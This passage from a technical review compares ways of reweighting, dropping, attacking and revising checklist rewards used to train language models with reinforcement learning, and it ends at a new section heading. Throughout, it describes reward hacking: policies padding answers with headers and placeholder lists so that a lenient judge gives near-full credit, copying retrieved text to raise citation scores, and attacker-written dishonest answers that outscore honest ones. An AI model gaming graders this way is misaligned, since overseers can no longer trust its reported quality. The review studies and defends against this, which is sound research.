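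The veto in *Focal Reward* also served a different purpose from the one in *Rubric Anchors*. Its "hard rules" covered facts, safety, format and explicit instructions. One rule required the response to be written in the first person as a named man, which policies often failed to do. If every sampled response breaks such a rule, a strict veto gives them all zero, and the policy gets no reward for improving anything else. A veto on flattery causes this problem less often because a model can easily leave flattery out.

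The weighted sum may also have needed less correction in *Focal Reward*. The judge graded softer qualities from 0 to 10, so briefly mentioning a topic would not necessarily earn full credit. The paper's two example checklists have six and seven criteria, whereas ProRubric's medical checklists had about 30 yes-or-no criteria, which offered many more easy points.

An all-or-nothing reward can help when the user requires every criterion to be met. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained a model to follow complex instructions and tested it on a benchmark whose prompts have an average of 6 to 10 criteria, depending on the category. The benchmark counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion. The all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for a reward equal to the share of criteria met and 55.7 for an even mix of the two.

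The all-or-nothing reward had the advantage of matching the test exactly. It was probably not very sparse, since the trained model met every criterion on more than half of the test prompts. The rule is a much worse fit for a medical checklist with 30 criteria, because some of the criteria are useful extras and a small model may almost never meet all 30 in one response.

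## Reweighting criteria or dropping some at random

Reweighting and dropout are gentler remedies than a veto or a minimum score. They keep the checklist and the weighted sum, but change how much each criterion counts from one training step to the next. Reweighting shifts weight to the criteria that a policy still fails. Dropout ignores a random part of the checklist at every step, so that no single criterion reliably adds to the reward.

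Reweighting concentrates the reward on a few criteria, while dropping criteria at random (dropout) spreads it out. One reweighting method improved models in its developers' tests but did slightly worse than no intervention in the main study of dropout.

### Moving weight to unmet criteria

Focal Reward, Huang and colleagues' method, recalculates the weights for every group of responses. The judge compares the responses in pairs and scores them on each criterion, usually from 0 to 10. Under the original weights, a response's total, $R_i$, rises by two points for each clear win and one for each narrow win, and falls by the same amounts for clear and narrow losses.

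The method then estimates how fully the better responses already meet each criterion, which is the criterion's saturation:

$$P_k=\frac{1}{10}\sum_i r_i\,\bar s_{ik},\qquad r_i=\frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}$$

Here $\bar s_{ik}$ is the average score of response $i$ on criterion $k$, and $r_i$ is the influence of that response on the estimate. The best responses have the most influence, and a lower $T$ gives them more. The new weight is

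$$w'_k\propto w_k\,(1-P_k+\epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the shift. Huang and colleagues use $\gamma=2$. A criterion with a saturation of 0.5 then keeps about a quarter of its weight, and one with a saturation of 0.9 keeps about 1%. The method finally scales all the weights up so that their total stays the same.

For the prompt that asked for first-person role play, the criterion requiring the first person had a saturation of 0.55, while the other five were between 0.80 and 0.92. Focal Reward raised that criterion's share of the total weight from 37.5% to 78.2%. The policy trained with fixed weights wrote a third-person profile and scored 2 out of 10 on the criterion. The policy trained with Focal Reward wrote a first-person introduction and scored 10. Its answer was also about a third shorter.

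The next table shows average scores on the six benchmarks.

| Model | Best fixed weights | Focal Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.49 | 45.68 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.64 | 60.02 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.36 | 68.86 | 2.50 |

The largest gain was 8.5 points on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers. The gains on GPQA-Diamond were only 0.9 to 1.1 points, but that benchmark uses an answer key, so they could not have come from writing answers that a judge model scores too highly.

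On general prompts, responses passed the hard criteria more often than with fixed weights, and the easy ones about as often.

| Model | Hard, fixed weights | Hard, Focal Reward | Easy, fixed weights | Easy, Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 47.4% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.9% | 42.6% | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.4% | 34.5% | 88.1% | 87.8% |

On science prompts, the pass rate on hard criteria rose by 7.6 to 10.4 points. The answers were 17% to 32% shorter than with fixed weights, so longer answers do not explain the gain. Responses still failed the hard criteria more often than they passed them.

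The gain depended on updating the weights throughout training. When the researchers calculated the new weights once and froze them, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, about the same as with equal weights (46.1). With continuous updates, it averaged 48.6.

If nearly all responses include a vital drug warning, Focal Reward gives that criterion almost no weight, so the rare response that omits the warning loses very little reward. The weight rises again if more responses start to fail the criterion, which may be why performance on easy criteria barely fell in these tests, but an average could still hide a rare and dangerous omission.

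### Other ways to rebalance the signal

Reweighting can also happen after the judge's scores have become advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares responses on each reward separately before adding the results. Suppose a group has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns neither reward. Ordinary GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

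Normalising each criterion separately preserves information that GRPO discards, but it can strengthen easy criteria. If seven of eight responses include bullet points, the criterion's standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives the remaining response an advantage of about −2.6 on that criterion. If only half of the responses included bullet points, the ones without them would get −1.

In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang and colleagues correct for this with saturation-aware advantage reweighting. They also normalise each reward separately, but then multiply its weight by

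$$(1-s_k)^\gamma$$

where $s_k$ is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of the possible range. With $\gamma=1$ and a batch average of 7/8, the advantage of −2.6 shrinks to about −0.3. In maths training with separate rewards for correctness, length and format, the method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons.

Neither team tested checklists in these experiments. A reward for correctness applies to every prompt in a batch, but a checklist criterion about ibuprofen may apply to only one. A checklist version would therefore have to estimate each criterion's saturation from far fewer responses.

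Liu and colleagues also found that fixed weights often fail to set priorities. If one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the model tends to maximise it whatever the weights. They had more success when they gave the easy reward only if the hard one reached a threshold.

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, choose criteria by how much the sampled responses in a group differ on them. They first checked how many criteria could give an untrained model a training signal. Across two models and two datasets, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every sampled response, and 20% to 33% were met by none. About half of the criteria therefore gave no training signal, including about half of those with the highest weights.

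Their method, POW3R, adjusts the weights in four steps:

1. It calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts on each criterion across the responses to a prompt.
2. It divides this by the weighted average for the criterion's category, such as completeness or accuracy.
3. It moves the result halfway towards 1 and limits it to between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. It averages the result with earlier values and multiplies the criterion's weight by it the next time the prompt comes up.

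Each category keeps an equal share of the reward, so a category with many criteria can't count for more than the others. The limits also stop any criterion from losing more than about a third of its weight before the method rescales the category.

POW3R gives less weight to a criterion that every response fails, whereas Focal Reward would give it more. The extra weight would achieve nothing until some response scored better than the rest on that criterion.

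Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on HealthBench's English prompts and tested them on 500 hard ones, averaging three runs.

| Model | Untrained | Weighted sum | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R beat the weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points, and equal categories alone account for 30% to 60% of that gain. In a test with questions about images, POW3R also raised the share of responses that met every required criterion, for instance from 17.9% to 20.2% with Qwen3-VL-4B. Counting the image tests, it had the best score in 24 of 30 comparisons.

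### Withholding part of the checklist

*Rubric Dropout* explains the problem differently. A criterion that gives the same reward at every training step is a stable target, and many checklists share generic criteria such as "well-organized". Once a policy finds a trick for meeting one of these criteria, training reinforces the trick on every prompt whose checklist includes that criterion.

The remedy is to leave a random fraction $f$ of the criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. The subset changes at each step, but it must be the same for every response to a prompt, or comparing the responses would be meaningless. The judge still grades the whole checklist in one call, so dropping criteria requires no extra judging.

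The researchers explain why this might help with a calculation. Let $u_i$ be the advantage of response $i$ before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the advantage becomes random, with

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\,u_i,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,(s_{ik}-\bar s_k)^2$$

Suppose two responses each score 10 points above average. One gains all 10 points on a single criterion, and the other gains 1 point on each of ten criteria. If half of the criteria are dropped at random, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first response and only 1.6 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for a response that relies on one criterion, which should slow learning from it.

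This argument applies equally to a criterion that rewards an easy trick and one that checks an essential fact. Dropout could leave out one of the ibuprofen checklist's four criteria at a time. When it leaves out the factual criterion, the answer that wrongly calls the combination harmless gets the highest reward. Averaged over the four omissions, that answer's advantage rises from 0 to about +0.2, while the best correct answer's falls from +1.6 to +1.3. The changes don't cancel out because the scores are closer together without the factual criterion, and dividing by their smaller standard deviation magnifies the false answer's lead.

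*Rubric Dropout* mentions that developers could exempt criteria that must never be dropped, but does not test this. It presents the variance argument as motivation for the method and does not claim to have established the mechanism.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

Dropping one criterion achieves little if another covers nearly the same thing. For example, one medical prompt was a question about the usual age range for nursemaid's elbow, an arm injury in young children. Three of its 16 criteria concerned the injury becoming rare after about age 5, and one of those three required a section titled "Upper Age Limit".

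If three criteria cover the same requirement and a method drops each one independently half of the time, all three disappear together only one time in eight. *Rubric Dropout* therefore also tests block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit. The whole requirement then disappears about half of the time.

With about half of the checklist dropped, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across two subjects and three model sizes. The largest gain, for the medical 4B model, is unreliable because the researchers ran both methods twice and got opposite results. In the later pair of runs, which they used for the comparison, block dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout 23.1. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 25.1 and ordinary dropout 26.2.

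### What happened without dropout

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science checklists from Li and colleagues' collection. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to prompts outside the training data, using HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

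Without dropout, both judges' scores for the 8B medical policy rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The science policy's reference score declined much more, falling 21.5 points by step 600 from a peak of 67.5% near step 200.

The table shows the average reference scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Test | Model | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
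|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria at random raised the average score by up to 7.0 points on ResearchQA and 3.0 on HealthBench-Hard. The HealthBench-Hard gains are less convincing. The largest came from the 4B model with half of the criteria dropped, but a second run scored 23.1, almost exactly the score without dropout. Most settings had only one run, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

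The gains on ResearchQA are large enough to take more seriously, but dropout only slowed the decline there. The 8B policies trained with it still lost 16 to 18 points after their peaks. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have scored 67.5, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is or needs to keep training.

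In medical runs with the 8B model, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria raised the late reference score by 0.4 to 2.0 points, but dropping 60% lowered it by 0.5. The researchers had expected dropout to fail once the remaining criteria no longer covered all aspects of quality. The decline is small, but if their explanation is right, dropout needs a checklist broad enough to cover those aspects even after losing half of its criteria.

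### Which criteria dropout preserved

At step 600, the researchers compared how often the 8B policies met different kinds of test criteria, according to the reference judge.

| Test | Kind of criterion | No dropout | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | All clinical criteria | 50.2% | 54.1% |
| HealthBench-Hard | Context awareness (part of clinical) | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| HealthBench-Hard | Communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |
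| ResearchQA | Comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| ResearchQA | Limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| ResearchQA | Impact | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| ResearchQA | Examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |

The largest differences were on substantive criteria, such as comparing findings or fitting the advice to the patient's situation, while communication hardly changed. A remedy for selective optimisation should produce this pattern, although dropout does not identify the hard criteria or give them more weight.

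### Nearly full marks for superficial answers

Late in training, GPT-4o-mini gave the 8B policies between 94.8% and 98.0% of the available reward on the training prompts, with or without dropout. By its grading, the policies met almost the whole checklist, including the hard criteria, since skipping those would have lost a noticeable part of the reward.

The reference judge accepted far fewer criteria for the same answers. On HealthBench-Hard at step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the positively weighted criteria for the policy trained without dropout, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 48.7%. On ResearchQA, the figures were 89.5% and 46.0%. The opposite mistake, in which GPT-4o-mini rejected a criterion that the reference judge accepted, affected at most 2.5% of criteria.

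The main fault was therefore that these policies satisfied criteria only superficially. Late in training, their responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit. Such an answer can mention every item on a comprehensive checklist without properly addressing the difficult ones.

Judge errors are also a problem for reweighting. If the judge wrongly marks a hard criterion as met, the criterion looks saturated, and Focal Reward reduces its weight. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into their saturation estimates.

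### Why reweighting helped in some tests and not in others

*Rubric Dropout* also trained the 8B medical policy with POW3R. Its late reference score was 27.0, against 28.2 with no intervention, and it scored lower at every checkpoint compared. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on 42.2% of criteria, up from 40.4%. The researchers suggest that favouring criteria with mixed verdicts gives the most weight to those the policy is currently learning to game.

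| | Focal Reward's own test | POW3R's own test | POW3R in *Rubric Dropout* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets more weight | Criteria the best responses still fail | Criteria with mixed verdicts | Criteria with mixed verdicts |
| Length of training | 500 steps | Up to 664 steps | 600 steps |
| Training judge | Qwen3-80B-A3B | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-4o-mini |
| Final evaluation | Six benchmarks, one with an answer key | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
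| Change from fixed weights | +1.4 to +2.5 | +1.6 to +3.1 (HealthBench) | −1.2 |

*Rubric Dropout* did not test Focal Reward, and the result for POW3R is weak evidence about it because the two methods can move weight in opposite directions. If half of the responses meet one criterion and none meets another, POW3R moves weight towards the first and Focal Reward towards the second.

The version of POW3R in *Rubric Dropout* also lacked two of the original's parts. Its checklists had no category labels, so the method could not give categories equal shares. Equal shares had produced much of the gain in Tyagi and colleagues' HealthBench test. This version applied new weights immediately, without averaging them over time, so chance differences within one group could change the weights more.

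The number of training steps was similar in all three studies, so it can't explain the conflict by itself. But it is a poor measure of how strongly training optimises a policy. Tyagi and colleagues used a learning rate less than a third of the one in *Rubric Dropout*, and their HealthBench scores rose by less than five points, so their policies may not have trained far enough to over-optimise. In *Rubric Dropout*, the best checkpoint with POW3R scored 31.0, almost the same as the 31.2 without it, and POW3R did worse because its scores fell more steeply afterwards.

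The evaluations also differed in how independent they were. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano are separate judges, but they are closely related and may make the same mistakes, which would hide some reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini come from different developers. Huang and colleagues' gains on GPQA-Diamond don't depend on a judge, but multiple-choice science questions don't test whether longer answers have become padded or superficial.

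Chance alone may explain POW3R's 1.2-point deficit, which was measured in a single run. Two runs of ordinary dropout with the 4B model differed by 3.1 points. POW3R trailed at every checkpoint, but this adds little evidence because all the checkpoints came from the same run.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports a further comparison, with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge. POW3R averaged 74.7 on four sets of checklists, higher than the ordinary weighted sum at 73.8. DIVA, which also gives more weight to criteria with varied scores, averaged 73.1, lower than the weighted sum. These were also single runs.

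To save judging costs, the same researchers tried having the judge grade only a random half of the criteria, which resembles 50% dropout. With the ordinary weighted sum, this lowered the average share of criteria met by 2.3 points. They tested the policies on the same kinds of checklists used in training, so the result doesn't show whether dropout would have helped on unfamiliar ones. But a strong judge such as GPT-5.5 probably makes fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit, so withholding criteria mostly discards useful information.

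## Finding and filling gaps in the checklist

Reweighting and dropout change how much the existing criteria count, but neither can penalise a fault that no criterion covers. To do that, developers have to find what the checklist is missing. They can look before training, by writing bad answers that pass the checklist, or during training, by studying what the policy has started to do. Both approaches have improved the trained models, sometimes with very few added criteria.

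### Attacking a checklist before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that attacks a checklist before any policy trains on it. In one example, a checklist about France's capital only requires the response to name Paris, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia earns the full reward. The repaired checklist also checks the location.

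The method works in six steps:

1. A language model drafts a checklist from the prompt.
2. An attacker reads the checklist and writes a complete response that should meet every criterion but fail the task. It also describes the defect.
3. The judge grades the response. The attack counts only if the response earns the full reward.
4. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the score, decides whether the defect is real and does serious harm.
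5. A repair agent makes the smallest change to the checklist that would catch this defect and similar ones.
6. The judge grades the same response again. The change stands only if the response now fails a criterion and a reviewer agrees that the new checklist keeps the other valid requirements and still accepts correct alternatives.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. The attacker and the repair agent can look up earlier attacks and repairs, which helps them avoid repeating an attack or undoing a fix.

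For the ibuprofen question, an attacker could exploit the completeness criterion, which a response can meet even if it recommends a dangerous dose. The repair agent could rewrite that criterion to state the maximum safe dose, and the checklist would still have four criteria.

### Better lists of almost the same length

Yang and colleagues tested the checklists on nine sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They counted a checklist as right about a pair if the better response scored higher on it, and counted a tie as half right.

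| How the checklist was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drafted once from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes defects but writes no response | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes a passing response, with no deliberate or confirmed defect | 72.8% |
| Refined with Zhang and colleagues' method | 74.0% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

The full method beat the best alternative by 3.12 points. Describing defects alone added 1.6 points to the first draft, and writing responses without deliberate defects added 2.7, but combining the two added 7.0. Having a model criticise its own checklist apparently helps little unless it must prove each flaw with a response that passes. On two of the nine sets, describing defects without proof made the checklists worse than the first drafts, perhaps because some repairs penalised good responses.

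Better coverage did not require much longer checklists. On the JudgeBench benchmark, the average length rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria while accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6%, so most of the improvement must have come from changing what the criteria checked.

The researchers then trained three small policies on checklists for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the other two, Zhang and colleagues' method scored less than 0.4 points higher, and RubricArmor scored higher once the benchmarks corrected for length or style.

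The gain varied by model. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for Zhang and colleagues' method. With Qwen3-4B, it rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%, and first-draft checklists already gave 41.7%.

The policies also did better on HealthBench-Hard, although they trained on general requests. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score rose from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 29.6 for first-draft checklists. Yang and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the method never used the test criteria, which physicians wrote. But GPT-4.1 graded the final answers and the closely related GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training reward, so the scores could hide weaknesses that the two graders share.

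### Defects that the attacker can't see

A repair can fix only a defect that the attacker produces and the quality judge detects. In these experiments, the same model drafted the checklist, attacked it, judged the defects, made the repairs and reviewed them. If that model lacks the information that ibuprofen can interfere with blood-pressure medicine, the attacker won't deliberately leave out the warning, and the quality judge won't detect that it is missing. The quality judge can also wrongly confirm a defect, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can end up in the checklist.

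The gain from attack and repair depended heavily on the model. First drafts by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate on JudgeBench, at 62.1% and 61.5%. Attack and repair added 11.5 points for Gemini but only 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The researchers always changed the model in every role at once, so the experiments don't show whether an attacker and a quality judge from different developers would find more gaps.

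### Questions the evidence cannot answer

A second project, *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), measured how often a determined attacker can beat a checklist written by a current model. It collected 169 tasks in which a question demands a firm conclusion that the supplied documents do not support. The honest response is to explain why the documents can't settle the question.

One task is to give a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no prevention trials and give no such probability. A checklist written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials exist. An attacker's response that answered 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest response scored 36.

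In the main test, 11 models wrote checklists from the question and the documents, with no hint that the task had no answer. Claude Opus 5 then wrote a response to beat each checklist, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the response. A verifier, also Claude Opus 5, compared the response with a certificate listing what an honest answer may and may not claim. A checklist counted as exploited if the dishonest response scored at least as high as the honest one.

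| Checklist | Exploited on 150 tasks | Exploited on 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Written by one of 11 models | 8% to 26% | 36% to 98% |
| Generic list that rewards decisive answers | – | 64% |
| Written from the certificate | – | 0% |

The problem is less common than the hard tasks suggest, because Qin and colleagues chose them from tasks where at least two of three earlier models' checklists had failed. Most failures came from tasks with too little evidence or with sources that contradict each other. Checklists from three Claude models never failed when the question rested on a false premise.

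On the hard tasks, seven of the 11 models did no better than the generic list, while the four most robust models beat it. The researchers suggest that an attacker can learn from a detailed criterion such as "state the threshold" exactly which unsupported claim to make. Adding specific criteria can therefore make a checklist easier to exploit if the criteria assume that an answer exists.

A simple instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the exploitation rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the Sonnet 5 reduction was clearly larger than chance would explain.

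The rates depend heavily on the verifier. The researchers changed only the model that checked the attacks against the certificates, keeping the same 45 checklists by Opus 5, the same attacks and the same judge's scores. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash. The other two verifiers agreed with all 15 violations that Opus found, but all three used the same certificates, so a mistake in a certificate could affect all of their results.

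The same caution applies to the perfect result for the certificate-based checklists, because the verifier used those certificates to decide what counted as a violation. The result shows that a writer who knows the limits of the evidence can produce a much safer checklist, but it doesn't show that such a checklist is completely safe.

An attacker told to ignore honesty is also a harsher test than ordinary sampling. In a small experiment with no attacker, Sonnet answered 18 of the hard tasks five times each without seeing the checklist. At least one answer was honest in 13 tasks, and in all 13 an honest answer got the highest checklist score. Reinforcement learning searches much harder than picking the best of five answers, so its risk is probably between the risks found in the two tests.

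### Telling excellent responses from good ones

A checklist can be accurate about bad responses and still fail late in training, when the policy rarely produces them. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues derive how much errors at different reward levels matter. They assume that the true quality of the untrained policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward is spread the same way but may rank responses wrongly. The best policy for that reward then has an average true quality of

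$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $u$ is the reward, $q(u)$ is the true quality of responses with that reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives the highest-scoring responses most of the weight. With $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of responses by reward make up 63% of the trained policy's output. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.02$, they make up 99%, so almost nothing matters except whether the reward ranks the top responses correctly.

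First-draft checklists often fail to separate two strong responses because both meet the same criteria. To fix this, the researchers score a pool of responses from other models, take the top two, and ask GPT-4.1 how they differ. GPT-4.1 then adds or rewrites criteria to separate them, and the process repeats with the new top two. For a patient with serious symptoms, this produced a criterion that the response should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of two previously tied responses met.

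The table shows results for policies trained on health prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often the checklists agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two strong responses was better, with ties counted as wrong.

| Responses used to refine the checklist | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement on strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 21.7% | 30.0 | 40.3% |
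| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 29.1 | 42.2% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6 | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5 | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 47.9% |

Better responses led to better checklists, and several rounds of refinement helped more than one round did. The most refined checklists delayed the collapse in the win rate from about step 60 to about step 160, but the policy still over-optimised eventually.

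Only 6.6% of the refinements introduced penalties or prohibitions. Comparing two strong responses mostly shows what one includes and the other lacks, so it does little to fix the shortage of criteria that require something to be absent. Strong responses from other models also can't reveal bad behaviour that the policy has yet to develop.

### Revising the checklist as the policy changes

Three methods revise the checklist during training, when the policy's actual habits are visible.

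| Method | What triggers a change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | A difference between the current policy's response and a comparison response | New criteria join the original list |
| DR Tulu | Strengths or faults in the latest group of responses | New criteria replace ones that no longer separate responses |
| MetaRubric | Errors that the policy keeps making | Existing criteria get new wording and weights |

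*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with checklists written by people. At each step, the model o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses per prompt, each with one response from the current policy and one from either the starting model or the policy one step earlier. It turns differences that the checklist doesn't cover into new criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight additions.

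Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a checklist that requires the response to mention that limewater turns milky. A response that mentions this and adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid still gets full credit, while one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets no extra credit. Comparing the two responses can reveal both gaps. One criterion the method produced during training is that the response should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

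The researchers also derive a limit on how much missing criteria can distort training. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the direction in which the complete list of criteria would push the policy, and $g$ the direction in which the actual checklist pushes it. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g\rVert\le c\,\sum_{k\ \text{missing}}|w_k|$$

where $c$ depends on the policy and $w_k$ is the weight that missing criterion $k$ should have had. What matters is the total importance of the missing criteria, and adding trivial ones barely lowers the limit. The result assumes that the judge grades correctly and that the listed criteria already have the right weights.

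They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests with several kinds of checklist.

| Checklist | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With a universal requirement added | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With criteria drawn from pairs (previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

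New criteria drawn from pairs of responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over the human-written checklists. The new criteria evidently helped, but much of this gain seems to have come from longer answers, since correcting for length reduced it to 2.4 points. After that correction, the universal requirement, a fixed criterion about staying on topic and suiting the context, did almost as well. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, a policy trained on expert questions improved from 36.2% to 38.1%.

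DR Tulu is a model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. To train it, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) give each prompt a permanent set of criteria based on an initial web search. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also reads the sampled reports and everything the policy found while searching, then writes positive criteria for newly discovered facts or strengths and negative ones for bad habits. For instance, a policy can raise its citation score by copying retrieved text word for word, and a negative criterion can penalise this once it appears.

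To stop the list from growing indefinitely, the method drops any of these newer criteria on which all responses score the same. It ranks the rest by how much the scores vary and keeps only the top ones. This reduces the amount of judging, but it can also remove a criterion that penalises a bad behaviour as soon as the policy stops showing it. If the behaviour came back, the criterion would have to be rediscovered.

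Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, with gains of 6.4 to 16.0 points on each. These figures cover the whole training stage, which also rewarded correct formatting, searching and citations, so they don't show how much the changing criteria contributed.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on vague wording in existing criteria, which lets a judge give credit for something the response never does, rather than adding new criteria. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and a criterion required the response to ask where the patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time after GPT-5.5 deleted the content that a criterion required.

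At the end of each training stage, the method gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often. A model also proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The new wording is kept only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out responses, and if a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed. This review should prevent the checklist from drifting towards what the policy already does.

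On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with an answer key, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. This gain is for the whole method, which also checks whether the response contains evidence for each criterion. In some cases, other training algorithms did nearly as well. With Qwen3-8B, for example, DAPO reached 76.6% and MetaRubric 76.8%.

A more specific test kept the checklist's original wording and weights throughout training but left the other parts in place. The score fell by 3.17 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 4.40 on a benchmark of dental X-rays. This suggests that revising the checklist helps, though each setting had only one training run.

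### Comparing scores when the checklist moves

If the checklist changes during training, a reward of 0.6 at step 300 doesn't mean the same as 0.6 at step 100. The average could fall because the criteria became stricter, or rise because they became easier. This doesn't directly affect GRPO as long as all the responses in a group are scored on the same criteria, but it makes the reward a poor measure of progress and over-optimisation harder to spot.

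The simplest solution is to evaluate with a separate, fixed checklist. Rezaei and colleagues did this, using test checklists that contained only criteria written by people. Training with the new criteria raised scores on these checklists from 61.0 to 63.2 for general requests and from 39.2 to 41.5 for expert ones. Because the checklists were fixed, these gains can't come from the test becoming easier.

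Fan and Yoon also tested whether the final version of the moving list could be reused for other policies. This recovered only 5.0% of MetaRubric's total gain on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on the X-ray benchmark. Training with the final checklists gave a score of 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly below the 9.85 from keeping the original ones throughout. The researchers suggest that criteria adapted to a policy's late errors may be less useful at the start. Each setting was run only once, so the difference between the two fixed versions could be chance, but there is no sign that the final checklists were better in themselves.

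Fixed checklists are therefore easier to reuse and compare, while changing ones can be updated to cover faults that nobody predicted. A developer could combine the two by using attacks to find and fix gaps before training, then adding criteria later, but none of these experiments tested the combination.

### Extra penalties and a score for the whole response

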